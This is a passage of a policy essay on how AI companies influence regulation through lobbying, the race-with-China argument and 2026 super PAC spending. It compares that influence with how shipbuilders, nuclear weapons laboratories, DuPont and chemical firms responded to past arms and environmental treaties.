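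### Expertise that officials lack

Companies know more about their models than the officials who might regulate them. A former congressional staffer described how a cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. At a hearing, they gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company, which an official who knows less than the witness can't easily separate.

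A company can also influence officials by withholding information. One expert cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than it had about its earlier models. Congress would struggle to write rules about dangerous capabilities if only the developer knew what they were.

One channel is public comments, which researchers can read directly. When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

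Businesses cited less evidence overall in their public comments than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than other people's. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone.

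That doesn't rule out influence through comments. A company's most persuasive evidence may be its own test results, which it can describe without citing anything. The study also didn't check whether the agencies changed their plans. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other subjects, and its findings are mixed. Some studies found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

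Officials could depend less on companies if they had their own experts or could rely on outside ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would gain protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete to find the best way of checking developers. Because developers could choose among them, the bodies might also compete to be the most lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

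### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that a country must reject a safety rule because it would let a rival country get ahead. One expert in the 2024 interviews said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so it could win an arms race with China.

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. It also objected to state AI bills in general, saying that state rules could impose burdens that weakened the American economy and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government instead.

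Under this reasoning, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a country should drop the rules that slow it down, win the race, and deal with safety later from a position of strength. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are true, and he rejects all three.

The first is that a faster country will stay ahead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He thinks a lead that disappears that quickly isn't worth giving up safety rules for. But a small lead is also easier to lose. If the United States is four months ahead, a rule that delays it by six months would put it behind. A few months could matter a lot if AI is about to speed up its own development.

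The second argument is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. The carmakers' example shows that regulation doesn't always hold an industry back, though any particular AI rule may not help.

The third is that a country becomes safer by getting ahead without safeguards. He argues that such a country would face more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. This is his strongest point, because an American model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Americans whether or not China has a better model.

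He finds similar reasoning in China. The government dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, although it kept security assessments and strict content controls. Officials in each country can then point to the other's leniency as a reason for their own.

The best reply to Abiri is that some rules do slow developers down, so the size of the effect matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates the cost of the main state safety bills, which require large developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic risks and report the results. The testing might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. The author raises the estimate to 1 percent of training costs after talking to people at the laboratories about delays and staff time, and to 2 percent if later laws add outside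 audits.

The essay estimates that America's advantage in computing is about ten to one and gives it a lead of one to two years. Raising the cost of training by 2 percent would cut the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If the lead depends on the logarithm of the computing advantage, it would shrink by about three to six days.

The same calculation gives a very different result for pacing. If the United States alone halved the computing it used for training, its advantage would fall to five to one, and it would lose about four to seven months. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to rules on testing and disclosure, but a serious one to a training limit that binds only one country. It is much weaker against a limit that binds both countries and that each can verify.

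Rules on how people use AI could also slow a country down. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covers schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. They would have to assess their systems every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. The author worries that some small organisations would avoid AI, while China, whose strategy depends on adopting AI quickly, pressed ahead.

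Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against writing laws for new technologies, on the grounds that they discourage experiments and protect established companies, which help to write them. He would rely instead on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. That works well when a chatbot defames someone, but less well when a disaster is so large that the company responsible could never pay for it.

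Chip exports can test whether people who use the race argument mean it. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that selling China advanced chips could reduce America's computing advantage to about two to one. Any safety bill then under discussion would have reduced that advantage far less. David Sacks opposed AI safety regulation because of the race but supported chip sales. His view is that the sales hold back China's own chipmakers. If that is right, his two positions are consistent.

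### The 2026 elections

AI money entered American elections on a large scale through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First launched months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

The table combines figures from NDTV Profit (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

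| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
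| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Sledge reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be used on elections. A nonprofit that receives such a gift may find it easier to raise other money for campaigns, so the condition doesn't completely separate Anthropic from the elections.

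The totals depend on what people count. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, much less than the two networks' figures combined. By either total, AI groups were not the biggest spenders. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Sledge, federal records show that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about two fifths of their total spending on primaries.

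Bores lost, and Leading the Future could claim a victory. But his side had outspent it by almost two to one, so money alone didn't decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted fewer supporters of regulation in Congress, it got little for its $8 million. It may still have frightened other legislators who were considering writing an AI law.

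Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Stan. NDTV Profit puts the figure at more than $4.1 million. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

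In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a count by Fortune that Stan reports. Republicans did badly across the country that night, so the losses are weak evidence about whether the AI money worked.

A group's win rate is a poor measure of its money's effect when it gives to candidates who would have won anyway. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance, it should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money makes no difference. On the same assumption, a group that backs 17 candidates in even races should expect 8 or 9 winners, and will get 10 or more nearly a third of the time by luck. Leading the Future's 41 winners and Public First's 10 could therefore both have happened without the money changing any result.

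Better evidence would come from close races that one network entered and the other ignored. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her Democratic primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The money could have decided a race that close, but so could many other factors.

Giving to a safe candidate can still be useful, because the candidate will be in Congress next year and may take the donor's calls. But Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

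Politicians also have to think about voters. Two thirds of respondents to the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the race argument, "beat China," did not resonate in the places where her party most needed it to.

### New York's law and the attempt to override it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it.

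Opponents of the RAISE Act got a much weaker law but did not block it. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the law now relies mainly on disclosure and reporting. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

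Leading the Future spent its $8 million against Bores six months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. By then it was too late to stop the law, but the group could still punish him and warn others.

Companies had meanwhile asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Abiri reports that Google requested pre-emption of state laws on frontier models in March 2025. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

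Trump tried another route in December 2025, when he told the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, though Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on such laws. In July 2026 Fakti.bg, citing the Financial Times, reported that AI companies had failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook that November.

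The companies had an easier task when they wanted Congress to do nothing. A federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators can stop it. But a federal law that overrides state laws normally needs 60 votes too, so the same rules also protect the state laws the companies dislike.

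Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, have both won U.S. House seats with help from Public First.

### How much influence can anyone show?

We can compare what companies wanted with what happened, starting with the cases where the record is clearest.

| What they wanted | What happened | Evidence that pressure mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | The House agreed and the Senate refused | Some influence in the House, but the campaign failed |
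| No RAISE Act, or a weaker one | A weaker one | Fairly strong, since the governor changed the bill after companies objected |
| Permission for Nvidia to sell H200s to China | Permission, with a 25 percent charge | Fairly strong, since Huang negotiated with Trump |
| Bores out of Congress | He lost to another supporter of AI safety | Weak |
| No binding federal limits on frontier training | None so far | Unclear |

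The companies did best when one person could make the decision. Hochul could rewrite the RAISE Act before signing it, and Trump could approve the chip sales. They did worst when they needed many senators to vote publicly for something. These are only a few cases, and in both successes the person deciding may have already agreed with the companies. Hochul, for example, might have wanted a law that matched California's even without lobbying.

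The lack of a federal limit on training is the outcome that matters most for safety agreements, and the hardest to explain. Companies with a stake in continued competition didn't want a limit, but their lobbying may not be the reason there isn't one. Any of three other facts could explain it: Congress passes few laws on any subject, the president opposes slowing AI down, and until 2026 the leading laboratories weren't asking for a limit either.

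The experts interviewed in 2024 thought that companies' greatest influence was over the agenda, the kind of influence that leaves the least evidence. If a senator never drafts a bill because she has heard for years that regulation would let China win the AI race, there is no vote or amendment to study. Researchers could look for such influence by asking legislative staff which proposals they dropped and why, or by comparing states where companies lobbied early with similar states where they didn't.

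## What happened when earlier agreements threatened someone's income?

Shipbuilders, weapons laboratories and chemical companies have all faced treaties that threatened their income. Some fought the treaties and others ended up supporting them. Cabinet papers, court records and sworn testimony from these disputes are now public, so historians can often check what the interested parties did and whether it worked.

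### Shipbuilders and the Geneva conference

In 1929 a lobbyist named William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *National Affairs*, he said he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up the Geneva Disarmament Conference" two years earlier and that the companies had paid him only $25,000.

President Calvin Coolidge had called the Geneva conference to extend the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies rushed to build them just under the 10,000 tons at which a warship counted as a battleship. A deal at Geneva would have meant fewer orders for American shipyards. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 cruisers at up to $17 million each.

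Shearer spent six weeks in Geneva handing out statistics meant to keep the British and the Americans apart, and took credit when the conference failed, according to Time's *Army & Navy*. Drew Pearson, a reporter at the conference, testified that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed to have a real influence against goodwill between the two countries, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). William Bridgeman, a British delegate, complained of "gross misrepresentation of our objects", according to the newspaper report *Against Britain*. Bridgeman had said that Britain would not dispute the American claim to an equal navy, and he believed someone had deliberately twisted his words.

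Shearer's account changed with his audience. When he sued for pay, he needed to show that he had wrecked the conference. But he told a Senate committee that he did not claim to have broken it up and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*.

Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers for reasons unrelated to Shearer. Britain wanted about 70 to protect its trade routes and food supplies, and was content for most to be small ships with six-inch guns. The United States wanted fewer but larger cruisers with eight-inch guns. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, describes how Coolidge refused to depart from the American plan while the British cabinet called its delegates home and insisted on the smaller gun. Shearer had no influence over the British ministers, most of whom, according to Szudarek (2014)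 in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, thought a breakdown would be a lesser evil than accepting the American terms.

Shearer was also encouraging officers who already agreed with him. Admiral Frank Schofield, an adviser to the American delegation, wanted to adjourn because he feared a longer stay would produce a compromise he and most of his naval colleagues would dislike. Shearer may have made the talks more bitter, but the conference would probably have failed even if he had stayed home.

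The treaty of 1922 is the best evidence that shipbuilders could not decide the outcome. It required the United States to scrap 13 large warships under construction and two already afloat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Shipbuilders lost work more immediately than they would have under a cruiser limit, yet the treaty went ahead. Fanning thinks the main difference was that President Warren Harding badly wanted an agreement in 1922, whereas Coolidge wanted one in 1927 only if it came easily. The Americans also had a lead in battleships to trade away in 1922, but nothing similar to offer at Geneva.

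New leaders then settled much of the cruiser dispute. In 1929 the two governments agreed on a limit of 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*, and the London treaty of 1930 dealt with the heavy cruisers. The Shearer scandal broke between those two agreements and probably hurt the shipbuilders. Charles Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem Steel, told senators that hiring Shearer had been most unwise, the Australian Press Association reported.

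Shearer may have done more for the shipbuilders by lobbying Congress than at Geneva. According to the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*, he lobbied for the cruiser bill and wrote to one of the shipbuilders that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's progress. This was another boast to a client. But the shipbuilders would have gained from the failure at Geneva no matter who caused it. Szudarek quotes a Foreign Office official who predicted in February 1927 that if the conference produced no agreement, the case for building American cruisers would be "unassailable".

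The shipbuilders' spending also suggests that they cared more about winning a subsidy than about Shearer's work in Geneva. One of them testified that Shearer had received about $46,750, while American shipbuilders had spent $143,000, about three times as much, seeking a 1928 law to support merchant shipping, the Australian Press Association reported.

Naval limits ended when Japan walked out of talks in January 1936 because it would no longer accept a smaller navy than Britain or the United States. Here too, the collapse can be explained without shipbuilders' financial interests.

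Governments were the shipyards' main customers for warships, so a government that wanted fewer could stop ordering them. AI suppliers sell mainly to private companies, and a government that wanted those companies to buy fewer chips would have to pass a law or persuade them.

### What the Nye Committee found

Suspicion of arms makers grew in the early 1930s, and in 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate them. Over the next two years the committee documented bribes to foreign officials, deals between companies to divide markets, and signs that shipbuilders had colluded when bidding for navy contracts.

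The U.S. Senate's munitions committee did not establish that arms makers had brought the United States into the First World War, although many Americans came to believe it. The *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) conceded that the evidence did not show that munitions makers alone had started wars, which rarely have a single cause. It also found that almost none of the companies made only military goods. Some of the largest suppliers, such as General Electric, General Motors and DuPont, mainly served civilians, so they could profit from a war without depending on one.

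Nye failed to get the arms industry nationalised, but his committee inspired three neutrality acts in the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Senate's historical office. Those laws restricted arms sales to countries at war, which took some business from arms makers but also made it harder for the United States to help countries that Germany and Japan attacked. The committee was right that some companies profited from war scares, but the danger of war was real.

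### The weapons laboratories and nuclear test bans

Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed nuclear weapons and used test explosions to find out whether the designs worked. A ban on tests threatened their budgets, their staff and much of their purpose. Their stake was in public money and influence, since they had no shareholders.

By the mid-1950s, public opposition to nuclear testing had become an important political force, according to the National Academies. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout that scientists could measure in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

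The laboratories disagreed about the 1963 treaty. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it, while Edward Teller, who had co-founded Livermore, campaigned against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, asked for four safeguards in return for their support, including an active programme of underground tests and continued funding for the laboratories. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

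Those safeguards protected the laboratories well, but underground tests seem to have stayed legal because a ban on them was hard to verify. Eisenhower and Kennedy had both tried for a complete ban and could not agree with the Soviet Union on how to verify it, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Explosions in the atmosphere are easy to detect from far away, but in 1963 a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake.

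President Jimmy Carter tried again for a complete ban. On 20 May 1978 he decided to seek a five-year ban on all underground tests. The laboratories' directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, had argued at a U.S. Senate (1977) hearing that weapons deteriorate as they age and that nobody could be sure a repaired weapon would work without testing it.

The Federation of American Scientists welcomed Carter's decision and disputed the directors' belief that the laboratories had to stay open indefinitely. According to the minutes of one meeting, government officials generally agreed that even tiny nuclear experiments, equal to a few pounds or tons of explosive, would be "useful for maintaining the laboratories" and would help with stockpile problems. The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department wanted a much higher limit of three to five kilotons, according to the Office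 of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. The Joint Chiefs opposed the treaty partly because the laboratory directors said they could not maintain enough confidence in the weapons without testing.

In June 1978 Agnew and Batzel made their case to Carter in person, and Agnew later claimed they had changed Carter's mind. In August, Bradbury and two other weapons scientists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, wrote to Carter that inspecting old weapons and rebuilding them to the original design would keep them reliable. Bradbury and Mark had retired from Los Alamos and no longer had a budget to defend. The disagreement suggests that running a laboratory affected how the directors saw the risk, though the retired scientists also knew less about the newest weapons.

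Kincade notes in *Banning nuclear tests* that during Carter's presidency the debate shifted from whether the United States could catch the Soviet Union cheating to whether American weapons would still work. Opponents may have looked for a new objection as the old one weakened, but both concerns were reasonable, and the old one had not gone away.

Carter's treaty also had problems unrelated to the laboratories. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, Britain objected to hosting several seismic stations, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The laboratories helped delay the treaty until relations with the Soviet Union became too bad to finish it, but they might not have been able to stop it in a calmer period.

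After the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States carried out its last one in September 1992. In 1995 President Bill Clinton backed a permanent ban on test explosions of any size. In return, the laboratories received a Stockpile Stewardship Program, at about $4.5 billion a year, to study ageing weapons with supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments without nuclear explosions. Clinton also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if he could no longer certify that an essential weapon was safe and reliable.

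Critics saw this as a payoff. In their January newsletter, Silverstein and Cockburn (1996) promised an account of how the laboratories "Will Stay in Business" despite the ban. But a government can defend a payment more easily if it is also useful, and the programme had a technical purpose, since a government that gives up testing needs another way to check its weapons. According to a Department of Defense history, the Joint Chiefs said as early as 1977 that the laboratories' work would become critical if underground testing ended.

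The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 67 needed. A few days earlier, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had testified that the weapons were safe and reliable, but said they could not guarantee this indefinitely without tests. Opponents of the treaty emphasised these doubts. The directors then issued a joint statement expressing confidence that a fully funded research programme could maintain the weapons without tests.

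The money had therefore turned the laboratories from opponents into hesitant supporters, but as Putnam would have predicted, a side payment to people without a vote did not secure approval. It did not win the votes of Republican senators, many of whom distrusted Clinton, doubted that the ban could be verified, and questioned whether it would stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Clinton's case rested mainly on that last point. According to the chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing, five of the seven reasons the White House gave for ratifying the treaty concerned the spread of nuclear weapons.

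Even so, the United States carried out no nuclear tests in the 25 years after the vote. The research money probably helped by letting the laboratories keep their scientists and certify the weapons without tests. The compensation was also small by the standards of the AI industry, where Nvidia now takes in $4.5 billion from data centres in about four days.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, one of the companies Nye investigated, later became the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

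DuPont responded by funding research and opposing regulation. It also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they damaged health by depleting ozone. Many American consumers switched away from aerosols without waiting for that evidence, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998). In 1980 it helped set up an industry alliance to oppose further limits.

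DuPont changed its position twice. In September 1986 it called for worldwide limits on CFC emissions and then supported the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required producers to halve production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 it announced it would phase out CFCs. Three weeks earlier its chairman, Richard Heckert, had said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

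The most popular explanation is that DuPont expected to make more money from substitutes. CFCs were a cheap commodity, and the fall in aerosol sales had left American producers with too many factories. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much and that only a few large companies had the skill to make them. According to Dialogue Earth, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market", meaning pounds in weight.

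DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs with a more expensive substitute, even if customers bought less of it. Its CFC business earned about 3 percent of sales after tax in the early 1980s. Suppose it sold 100 pounds of CFCs at $1 a pound and made $3. If customers then bought only 40 pounds of a substitute, but at $5 a pound, sales would double to $200. DuPont would make $6 at the old margin and $20 at a margin of 10 percent. But it would first have to build new factories, and it eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

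Customers would not have paid $5 for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs for $1, so the market for substitutes depended on a law restricting CFCs. DuPont made the same point in 1986, when it blamed both the market and regulators for failing to provide an incentive to develop substitutes. It estimated that substitutes could be ready about five years after such an incentive existed.

DuPont's spending makes it unlikely that the company had already made the secret breakthrough European producers suspected. Smith finds that DuPont spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s, and that its research budget for them reached normal levels for the company only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, it committed more than $30 million that year and more than $45 million in 1989. DuPont had a promising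 idea in 1986 but waited for the treaty before investing heavily. Its CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so the older theory that it wanted a ban because they were running out is even weaker.

DuPont said that it followed the science. That explains its actions in 1988 better than those in 1986. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but in 1986 researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, although DuPont's own scientists concluded that summer that growing production would significantly reduce ozone. In March 1988 an international panel, which included one of those scientists, reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its phase-out within about a week. The market for substitutes had not changed in that time, so the panel's report is the most likely reason for the reversal.

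Maxwell and Briscoe give less weight to the scientific explanation. They argue that DuPont's managers had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would lead to stricter rules. One executive also wanted DuPont to announce its decision before its competitors did, to get most of the credit. Even if all of this is true, the panel's report would still have determined when DuPont acted.

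DuPont wanted a treaty because it feared American rules. The 1978 aerosol ban had applied only to American companies, while European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result. By 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency was talking about an 85 percent cut, and DuPont's environmental manager thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's rivals too. DuPont supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

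Liability is the weakest of the usual explanations for DuPont's phase-out of CFCs. DuPont might have feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer, but a patient would have struggled to prove that one company's chemicals had caused a particular tumour. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, don't list liability among the causes. DuPont also kept making CFCs until at least 1995, which would have been strange if lawsuits were its main worry. Its reputation mattered more, and shortly before the phase-out, three senators publicly reminded the company of its promise to stop.

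DuPont could afford to change course because the $600 million of CFCs it sold each year made up only about 2 percent of its total sales. Fear of American regulation gave it a reason to want a treaty, and it would otherwise have had little reason to act in 1986. The substitutes meant that a treaty need not cost it much. Without them, it might have asked for much weaker limits.

The protocol also gave countries that might have refused reasons to join. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and poorer countries got more time to comply. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. The treaty has since ended about 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

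DuPont's gamble was riskier than it looks in hindsight. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. A company considering a similar deal might reasonably worry that governments will tighten the rules again.

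Nvidia is in a very different position from DuPont, because nearly all of its revenue comes from data centres. Replacing CFCs also affected the public relatively little, since a refrigerator keeps food just as cold with another gas, and the gas is a small part of the refrigerator's price. Nobody knows of a substitute for frontier training that would give users the same improvements.

### Why chemical companies backed the weapons ban

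In 1926 the American chemical industry helped block US ratification of the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The American Chemical Society campaigned against the treaty, and the Senate shelved it without a vote. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. It also allows international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, which could have exposed trade secrets. This time the main American industry group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the agreement despite that risk. Its members had spent years advising the negotiators and hosting trial inspections, and the final text included rules to protect confidential information.

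Chemical companies had almost no weapons income to lose. The government had made most of America's chemical weapons in its own plants, and many companies no longer wanted the business. In 1990 two of them refused to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas. The industry's reputation was worth far more to it than these sales, especially after Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s that were made partly with materials from Western suppliers.

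Staying outside the convention would also have cost the industry money. Many chemicals that can be turned into weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. The convention bans members from trading such chemicals with non-members, starting three years after it came into force. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify.

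That was only about 1 percent of American chemical exports, and the association made the estimate itself while lobbying for the treaty. But the estimate let supporters argue that rejecting the convention would hurt American business. Companies in other countries had the same reason to press their governments to join.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force. Industry support probably helped, but so did other things. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a law from the 1980s. President Clinton made concessions to Republican senators, and Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in the 1996 election, endorsed the treaty the day before the vote.

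The chemical industry accepted inspections to protect its large peaceful business from association with the small and shameful trade in chemical weapons. AI companies can't separate the peaceful part of their business from the dangerous part so easily, because the general abilities that make a model dangerous are often what customers pay for.

### The conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table shows which were present for those whose income was at stake or for the governments that had to agree.

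| Agreement | Substitute income | Equal rules for rivals | Cost of staying outside | Compensation | Undeniable harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Little for shipyards | Agreed ratios | An expensive naval race | None in the treaty | Cost of the race | Succeeded |
| Geneva, 1927 | Little for shipyards | Disputed | Weak | None | Weak | Failed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Underground tests | Yes | Weak | Funding for laboratories | Fallout | Succeeded |
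| Carter's test ban | Uncertain | Yes, but hard to verify | Weak | None settled | Weak | Failed |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Stockpile research | Yes, but verification disputed | Weak | About $4.5 billion a year | Weak | Tests stopped, Senate refused |
| Ozone, 1987 | Dearer chemicals | Yes, with more time for poorer countries | Trade limits | Fund for poorer countries, from 1990 | Ozone hole | Succeeded |
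| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Business already civilian | Yes | Trade limits | None for industry | Iraq's attacks | Succeeded |

Equal rules seem to matter most, because every successful agreement had them and the Geneva conference broke down over them. Countries can still disagree about what counts as equal. At Geneva, Britain accepted in principle that the American navy could match its own, but the two countries could not agree on how to compare a large cruiser with a small one.

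Substitute income is often less essential than it was for DuPont. The shipyards had little work to replace the warship orders they lost under the 1922 naval treaty, which succeeded because they had no way to block it. Substitute income matters most when those who would lose money can stop an agreement or are needed to carry it out. For example, only chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, and only the weapons laboratories could vouch for the reliability of nuclear weapons without tests.

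Trade limits appear only in the two chemical treaties. They work when outsiders need to buy from members or want to sell to them. A nuclear test ban offers no such leverage because nuclear tests aren't traded.

Visible harm helps to bring about an agreement, but the agreement can end up covering only the harm people see. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear tests, and much of the public pressure ended with it. The weapons laboratories kept testing underground, and governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996.

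Seven agreements are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, the discovery of the ozone hole made governments more willing to regulate, and the prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing. The nuclear laboratories are the closest example to a controlled comparison, because the same two institutions resisted a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1978 but accepted one in 1995. By then they had been offered billions of dollars for other work, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so the money alone can't explain the change.

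## What makes companies and governments change their position?

Outsiders can't read the AI equivalent of the cabinet papers that historians use to study the naval and nuclear treaties. We mostly know what each company or government said and when, so it's easy to find out what came just before a change of position but much harder to find out what caused it.

### OpenAI asks for rules

In 2024 a California bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in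 September.

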